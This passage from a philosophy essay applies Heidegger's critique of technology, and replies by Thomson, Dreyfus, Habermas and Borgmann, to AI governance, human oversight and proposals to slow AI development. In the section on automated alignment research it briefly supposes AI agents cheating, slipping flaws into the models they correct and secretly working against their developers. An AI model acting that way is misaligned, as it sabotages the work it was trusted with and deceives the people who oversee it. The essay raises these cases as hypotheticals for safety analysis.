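| System | What a Heideggerian can point to | What people need to know before allowing it |
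|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Living matter appears as a supply of drug targets | Who can use it, and whether it helps them design poisons |
| Companion chatbot | A lonely person appears as a supply of attention | What its training rewards, and how its users are after a year |
| Autonomous weapon | People appear as targets to process | Whether it can tell soldiers from civilians, and who answers for mistakes |

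The descriptions in the middle column are fair, but they are so easy to write that they tell us little. The concept does separate the protein model from the other two, because Heidegger thought it worse for people to become standing reserve than for things to. But it groups the chatbot with the weapon, although only the weapon is built to kill. Landmines hardly calculate at all, yet they can kill a farmer decades after the war they were laid for. The governments that banned them did so because mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

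The concept also struggles to distinguish between systems of the same kind. Suppose one company trains its companion chatbot to keep a widower talking for as long as possible, and another trains its chatbot to suggest that he ring his daughter. A Heideggerian can say that the first company treats his grief as stock. This is a real distinction, and the sort of difference in design that Feenberg has in mind, but most people would reach the same verdict by saying that the company is exploiting him. The concept doesn't provide even this distinction between uses of the protein model, because a laboratory that uses it to develop a malaria vaccine and one that uses it to develop a toxin both treat proteins as material to order.

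Thomson's own treatment of gene editing follows the same pattern. His example is the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who in 2018 announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to protect them from HIV. Thomson objects that He worked in secret, misled the parents, had safer ways to prevent infection, and risked passing unintended changes on to later generations. These are good objections, and Thomson makes them without mentioning enframing.

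Thomson does use the concept to single out one technology, heritable gene editing. Thomson thinks such editing could make Heidegger's danger permanent if people deliberately or accidentally edited out the capacity to understand things in more than one way. An ordinary safety review might miss this specific risk. The warning applies only to edits that affect this capacity, though, and the twins' edit was not meant to. It targeted a receptor that the virus uses to enter cells.

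### "Only a god can still save us"

The second complaint against Heidegger is that his critique leads to *quietism*, the view that people should accept their situation and not try to change it. This complaint is separate from the first because a critique that cannot rank technologies might still tell people how to respond to all of them. When the *Spiegel* interviewer pressed him in 1966 on what philosophy could do, Heidegger said that neither philosophy nor any merely human effort could directly change the state of the world. He added that "only a god can still save us" and that people could at most prepare, through thinking and poetry, for the god to appear or stay away.

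Feenberg reads this as despair. He argues that Heidegger left himself no way out by holding that any active attempt to get beyond the technological age would only be more technology. Marcuse had accused Heidegger of a "hopeless heteronomism", meaning that he no longer believed people could choose their own ends in life as well as the means.

The German social philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the charge political in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). He argued that Heidegger's later talk of being contains no claim definite enough to dispute, yet leaves readers ready to obey some higher authority without knowing which. He thought Heidegger had come to talk this way because attributing events to the history of being let him treat his own support for Hitler as an error that fate had made through him, for which he did not have to answer.

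Habermas may be right about Heidegger's motives, but that doesn't refute Heidegger's claims, since people can reach true conclusions for bad reasons. Habermas also exaggerates how empty those claims are, because the claim that modern physics prepared the way for modern machines is definite enough for historians to dispute. His point about authority is much stronger, because someone who waits for a saving power that human beings can't judge has no way to recognise the wrong one. In the same interview, Heidegger said he was not convinced that democracy was the right political system for a technological age, and Thomson concedes that Heidegger's view of democracy was "excessively dim".

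### Thomson's reply to the charge of quietism

Thomson denies that Heidegger gives anyone an "alibi for inaction" on problems they can deal with directly. On his reading, Heidegger rejects only the belief that the one meaningful response is to control technology's history and fix its problems at once. Thomson thinks people who hold that belief will despair when control fails, or throw themselves into technology to forget about it. He says the demand for action on global warming is often quite right, because people have long known the basic steps. He also credits generations of activists with the consensus against using nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Heidegger's denial that any group can direct the atomic age.

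So far, this reply avoids quietism by permitting any action at all. An alignment researcher could accept it without changing anything about their work, and few engineers ever claimed that control was the only meaningful response to anything.

Thomson makes a further claim that keeps the critique from being empty. He believes that many technological problems are symptoms of the outlook Heidegger described, and that they will keep returning in new forms until people address that outlook. Refrigerants are a good test. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer has begun to recover, although nobody's understanding of being had changed. But manufacturers replaced many of those chemicals with others that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those too.

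Thomson could fairly call the second problem a recurrence. A chemist would say that the manufacturers had checked their new products for one kind of damage and should have checked for more. Both explanations fit the case, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. To show that the outlook explains something the chemist's account doesn't, Thomson would need cases in which people checked for every harm they could think of and the trouble came back because of how they understood what they were doing.

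### Dreyfus's reply

*Heidegger on gaining a free relation to technology* (Dreyfus, 1997) begins with Heidegger's wish to avoid both blindly pushing on with technology and helplessly rebelling against it. Dreyfus thinks the habit of treating everything as a resource has been building up since Plato. But as Thomson quotes him, "we are not stuck with it", because it is how our culture currently understands things, and cultures change.

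Dreyfus reads the remark about a god in the same spirit. He takes a god to be whatever gives a whole culture a new focus and a shared sense of what matters, as a temple did for the Greeks. He thought the 1969 Woodstock music festival came close. For a few days, many people there cared more about peace, nature and one another than about efficiency, but he thought their concerns were not broad or deep enough to sustain a culture. Nobody can bring about such a change through a crash programme like the Moon landings, but people can keep older practices alive so that a new culture has something to draw on.

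This interpretation has more content than Thomson's. Dreyfus describes what a successful change would look like, and an event can fall short of his standard, as Woodstock did. He also gives people something to do, even if protecting old practices is a modest task when companies are building new systems every month.

But his account does not answer Habermas. A political rally can also give a crowd a new focus and a shared sense of what matters, and in 1933 Heidegger thought he was seeing such a beginning. Anyone who wants to welcome the festival and resist the rally needs a standard from outside his account, such as whether the newcomers would let other people disagree with them.

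### Sorting devices and diagnosing people

Much of this dispute arises because people use one concept for two purposes. A concept used to sort devices should give different verdicts on devices that differ in ways people care about, and people who apply it should mostly agree. "Weapon that cannot distinguish civilians" does quite well on both counts. Enframing does poorly, as the farming sentence shows, and Heidegger's readers would lose little if they stopped using it to sort devices. Decisions about which AI systems to permit, test or ban need the kind of detail that Feenberg, Ihde and Verbeek ask for.

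A concept can also help diagnose how people relate to devices. Two hospital wards might use the same software to rank patients by urgency. On one ward, the nurses argue about the ranking every morning and sometimes go first to someone near the bottom. On the other, the nurses no longer argue, and when a visitor asks how her brother is, a nurse answers that he is not a priority. Because the software is the same, no classification of devices could distinguish the wards, but a Heideggerian can, provided that enframing is partial.

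We can reasonably ask more of a diagnosis than a vivid description. Observers should be able to agree on its signs, and it should lead them to expect something they otherwise wouldn't. The Heideggerian might predict that nurses on the second ward will gradually stop noticing whatever the software doesn't record. Researchers could test this by having an actor on each ward play a patient who has normal numbers but is plainly frightened, and recording whether anyone sits down with him.

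This kind of diagnosis doesn't rank the software against a companion chatbot or a drone, or show how to change the second ward. But it undermines the strongest form of quietism, because the nurses on the first ward keep the technological outlook in check by holding a meeting every morning. Heidegger could reply that a meeting on one ward does nothing to end an epoch, and he may be right, but the frightened patient is still better off on the ward that holds it.

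## What the critique would change in practice

The nurses who argue about their software's ranking every morning use it without letting it decide for them. Heidegger called this way of using devices releasement (*Gelassenheit*), and most of the practical advice his readers give about AI starts from it.

### Releasement

In the "Memorial Address", Heidegger says that it would be foolish to attack technology blindly and short-sighted to condemn it as the devil's work, since everyone depends on it. But he warns that people can depend on devices so heavily that they fall into bondage to them. He recommends saying yes to devices by using them and, at the same time, no by refusing to let them dominate us, so that we can "let go of them any time". He expects this relation to be simple and relaxed.

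In everyday German, *Gelassenheit* means calm or composure. Medieval mystics such as Meister Eckhart used the word for letting go of the world and giving oneself to God. Heidegger borrowed it, but in a dialogue he wrote in 1944–45, a speaker denies that releasement means giving up self-will in favour of God's will.

Heidegger pairs releasement with "openness to the mystery". He thinks technology has a meaning that people did not invent and cannot fully see, and that they should keep asking about it. He hopes the two attitudes will eventually give people a new rootedness, to replace the ties to home soil that big cities, radio and television were dissolving. He had been a member of the Nazi Party, which makes his talk of native soil uncomfortable, and readers who apply releasement to AI mostly omit that part.

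It is unclear whether Heidegger's releasement is an ability to let go of a device or an attitude toward it. A man with a pacemaker cannot let go of it whenever he likes. Heidegger could answer that the pacemaker does not determine what the man's life is for, but then releasement is an attitude, which other people can hardly check. For institutions, treating releasement as an ability is more useful. A hospital could switch off its patient-ranking software for a day and see whether the nurses still know whom to visit first.

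Capra finds a parallel in the *Daodejing*, a classic of ancient Chinese philosophy. It describes a small state whose people have boats, chariots and weapons but don't use them, although they could if they had to. This illustrates well what it means to be able to do without a technology. It also shows a limit to that ability, because a state can leave its weapons in store only as long as its neighbours let it.

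Heidegger gives conflicting advice about how to reach releasement. In the dialogue, a speaker says people can only wait, which supports the charge of quietism. In the address, he says releasement never happens by itself and grows only through "persistent, courageous thinking". The proposals for AI follow the address.

### Borgmann's focal practices

The American philosopher Albert Borgmann worked out what releasement might look like at home. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, he credited Heidegger with showing him "the problem that needed attention".

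Borgmann calls something a device if it supplies what people want and hides how it does so. A thermostat gives warmth without effort. A fireplace also gives warmth, but somebody has to fetch the wood and keep the fire going, and the family gathers round it. Borgmann calls the fireplace a *focal thing*, after the Latin word for hearth. Focal practices, such as running, playing music, or cooking and sharing a meal, take skill and attention, and are often tedious.

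Borgmann doesn't want people to give up devices. In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, he writes that technology promises to free people from misery and toil, and he thinks it has often done so. He distinguishes bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as preparing a meal for friends. In *The Moral Complexion of Consumption*, he recommends accepting effortless consumption in some parts of life and making room for focal things in others.

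This distinction sorts uses of AI better than enframing does. A tenant who asks a chatbot to explain an eviction letter in her own language sheds a bad burden. A man who has it write the speech for his brother's funeral gives up a good one, even if the speech is better than his own would have been. People will disagree about particular cases, and Borgmann's own judgments could be harsh. He denied that an online community could ever be a real substitute for meeting in person, and a deaf teenager whose only signing friends live hundreds of miles away might reasonably object.

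Borgmann also thought that judging devices one at a time misses their combined effect. Eating separately in front of screens does a family no harm on any one evening, but it may over ten years. He wanted governments to support trails, sports fields, festivals and, more controversially, religious celebrations. None of this conflicts with making AI safer, except that it costs money. It doesn't require Heidegger's philosophy either, since many parents who have never heard of him keep phones away from the dinner table.

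### Proposals for AI

The worth of a Heideggerian proposal depends partly on whether it recommends anything that ordinary safety work does not, whether people could have reached it without Heidegger, and whether it gets in the way of reducing risk.

A proposal from 2026 turns releasement into a review that a company or public body would carry out before introducing an AI system. Reviewers first ask how the system presents people. Hiring software trained on a firm's past employees, for example, presents each applicant as a forecast of productivity. A woman who retrained as an electrician at 45 may look like a poor prospect because the records contain few people like her. The reviewers then ask whether the system treats people mainly as stock. If it does, they examine it more closely before deciding whether to allow, change or refuse it. Software that helps a doctor read a scan could pass if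 the doctor still makes the judgement. The reviewers might keep AI out of some areas, such as grief, altogether.

The critique would add to ordinary safety work a review that can reject a system even if it works and does no measurable harm. Lawmakers have reached similar conclusions without Heidegger, since the European Union's AI Act bans some uses outright, including certain forms of social scoring. The review should not increase risk, because a pause before release also gives safety testers more time. Its main weakness is vagueness, since a company could get almost anything approved by promising that its software only "supports" human judgement. Supporters can reply that releasement is meant to shape people's judgement, not to supply rules, but reviewers still have to approve or reject each system.

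Shakeri's rule that people must make irreversible decisions is more definite. Many engineers would relax human oversight once a system had proved reliable. Shakeri calls this oversight "an ontological necessity", which no improvement in AI could remove.

Airbags are a difficult case for this rule. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, nobody can undo it, and it occasionally injures someone. Shakeri could say that engineers made the decision years earlier, when they set the trigger. But by that reasoning, a general who sends out an autonomous weapon has also decided in advance, and the rule no longer forbids much.

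The rule can also cause harm. Suppose software makes 1,000 irreversible medical decisions and gets 20 wrong. A doctor reviews them all and catches half of the mistakes, but she also overturns 3 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, which leaves about 39 wrong decisions instead of 20. The rule makes patients safer only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. If they don't, Shakeri has to argue that having someone who answers for each decision is worth the extra mistakes. That may be true in criminal sentencing, but it is hard to believe when a doctor is choosing a dose.

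Shakeri's reason for the rule also points to a different person, usually the patient in a hospital, because he wants the decision to rest with somebody who will live with the consequences. Doctors already ask for patients' consent, and European data protection law already gives people a right against certain decisions that software makes alone. Neither came from Heidegger, but Shakeri adds the claim that a person will always be needed, which matters only once the software is clearly better than the person.

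Shakeri also wants universities to teach "ontological literacy", meaning the ability to recognise what view of the world a tool brings with it and when calculation is the wrong approach. In one exercise, students investigate who collected a dataset, on what assumptions, and with what categories. Police arrest records are a good example because they show where officers went as well as where people committed crimes. If a police force uses software to maximise arrests, it may send more officers to streets where it has already made many arrests, make more there, and so appear to confirm the software's prediction.

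Shakeri takes this exercise from Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, not from Heidegger. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that developers publish much the same information. Heidegger's influence is clearer in the exercises about when not to optimise at all. These should make students better at safety work, since someone who habitually asks what a score doesn't measure is more likely to notice a misleading benchmark. But a graduate who asks such questions at an AI company needs a manager willing to act on the answers.

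### Handing alignment research to AI systems

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, automated researchers corrected measurable misbehaviour in small models quickly and cheaply, so companies will be tempted to give them more of the work. Safety researchers worry that the agents might cheat, or that their methods might fail on stronger models. A Heideggerian would also ask what happens to the people who used to do the research.

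Borgmann's idea of a device fits the case well. A company would order a better-behaved model and receive one without seeing the reasoning behind it. After some years, few of its employees might be able to tell a good correction from one that only looked good.

Heidegger's phrase about letting go of devices at any time suggests a test. If monitors found that the agents were slipping flaws into the models they were correcting, the company would have to stop using them at once and have its researchers continue the work themselves, which they could do only if they had kept in practice. The company should therefore reserve some alignment problems for people, even when agents would be faster, and expect its researchers to explain, without the agents' help, the corrections it adopts.

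People can reach this advice without Heidegger. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because pilots who rely on the autopilot can lose their skills. Following the advice means some corrections arrive later, but the company keeps a way to recover if the agents turn out to be untrustworthy.

The engineer and the Heideggerian disagree about who should decide what counts as misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues would leave people to choose or build the benchmarks. If agents began choosing them, the engineer would ask whether the new benchmarks caught more failures. The Heideggerian would object even if they did, because people would have stopped asking what they want from these systems. The engineer has the better case when a new benchmark detects a failure that could kill people, and a company would be reckless to ignore it. But agents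 can propose benchmarks for people to approve, as long as those people read the proposals.

### Slowing development

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the American government. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Pachocki, Sutskever and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

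The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the government to support an international effort to build such tools for automated AI development. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers wanted to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down immediately.

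They turned to governments because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race, and the numbers represent how well each one does.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

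A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A company that practised releasement on its own would get 0, and the other would keep racing. Suppose an agreement imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. If B slows down, A then gets 2 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by slowing down in both cases. But the penalty works only if somebody can detect racing, which is why the signers want new tools.

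Heidegger would have expected attempts to slow AI development to fail, since he denied that any group of people could slow or steer the history of the atomic age. Thomson also doubts that people could suspend AI development even if they broadly agreed to. In March 2023 nearly 35,000 people signed a letter asking for a pause of at least six months, and the companies carried on. Thomson compares the letter with a 1945 petition, organised by the physicist Leo Szilard and classified as secret by the military, that urged restraint in using the atomic bomb.

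Thomson's own history of gene editing is more encouraging. After patients died in early gene therapy experiments, researchers temporarily halted human trials. After the birth of the edited twins in China, nineteen countries imposed a moratorium on all gene editing of embryos. AI is probably harder to stop, because it has far more customers and governments see it as a source of military power. But Heidegger was wrong if he meant that people can never slow a technology.

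### Is a pause restraint or more control?

A surgeon may postpone an operation because the instruments aren't sterile or because she is no longer sure the patient wants it. The delays may be equally long, but in the first case she is only waiting until she can operate safely, while in the second she may decide not to operate at all.

Most recent proposals may reduce risk, but they don't require anyone to ask whether people want the technology. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the option of gaining time for security measures and stronger oversight. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relies on controls such as outside evaluators inside the laboratories. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, then went on to propose safety cases for training and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra pending further work. Altman and Brockman's December proposal came closer to asking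 what people want, because it would leave that choice to society.

A Heideggerian cannot simply prefer restraint to control, however, because restraint can require control. Governments that close a fishing ground so that the cod can recover need patrol boats to enforce the closure. Countries that agreed never to build a certain kind of AI would likewise have to inspect one another's data centres. Heidegger's question is what the inspections are for, and people will discuss it during a pause in AI development only if somebody puts it on the agenda.

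### Three ways to take the advice

Heidegger's readers often tell AI researchers to stop and think. The advice can mean at least three things in practice.

| Reading | What a company's safety team would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Stop technical work until people have thought through what AI is for | Lost safety work while others keep building |
| Question while working | Carry on, but give someone the time and authority to ask whether a system should exist | Some delay, and the chance of an empty ritual |
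| Move effort | Transfer some staff from testing models to studying how AI changes its users | Less work on catastrophic failures |

Heidegger wants reflection to go on alongside everyday business, so he does not quite recommend waiting. Since he never suggests that reflection will be finished, anyone who waited for it to end might wait forever.

How much harm waiting would do depends on how much time there is. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect AI systems that could replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff to arrive in the late 2020s. A 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the definitions,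 because AI could take over programming long before it surpassed the best lawyers and accountants. But the earlier milestone may matter more for safety, since automated programmers could speed up AI research.

A two-year wait from the end of 2026 would use up two-thirds of the time to the end of 2029, but only a twelfth of the time to the end of 2050. Even someone whose median date is 2050 thinks the systems are about as likely to arrive before then as after, so waiting on the assumption that 24 years remain would be a serious gamble.

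Advice to stop and think is dangerous when only safety researchers follow it, because developers will go on making the systems more capable but no safer. If developers stop while safety research continues, the risk may fall, although some patients will wait longer for drugs that AI would have helped to find.

Questioning while working takes much less time. A company that releases a model every six months could spend a week before each release discussing whether the model should exist, using about 4 per cent of its time. Thomson's advice to step back briefly is consistent with this reading, as are most of Shakeri's suggestions. The discussion might become a formality, which a company could guard against by publishing what changed as a result. If nothing had changed after ten releases, outsiders would have good reason to think that the company was ignoring the discussions.

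Moving effort would be harder for both sides. A company with 100 safety researchers might assign five of them to follow several thousand users of its companion chatbot for three years, and find out whether they still see their friends and can still make plans without asking it. Researchers don't need Heidegger to design such a study, but his readers have a particular reason to want one. The company would lose very little safety if the five researchers had been making the chatbot's tone friendlier, but it might lose a great deal if they had been looking for signs that its models were secretly working against their developers. None of the Heideggerians discussed here says which team should give up its staff.
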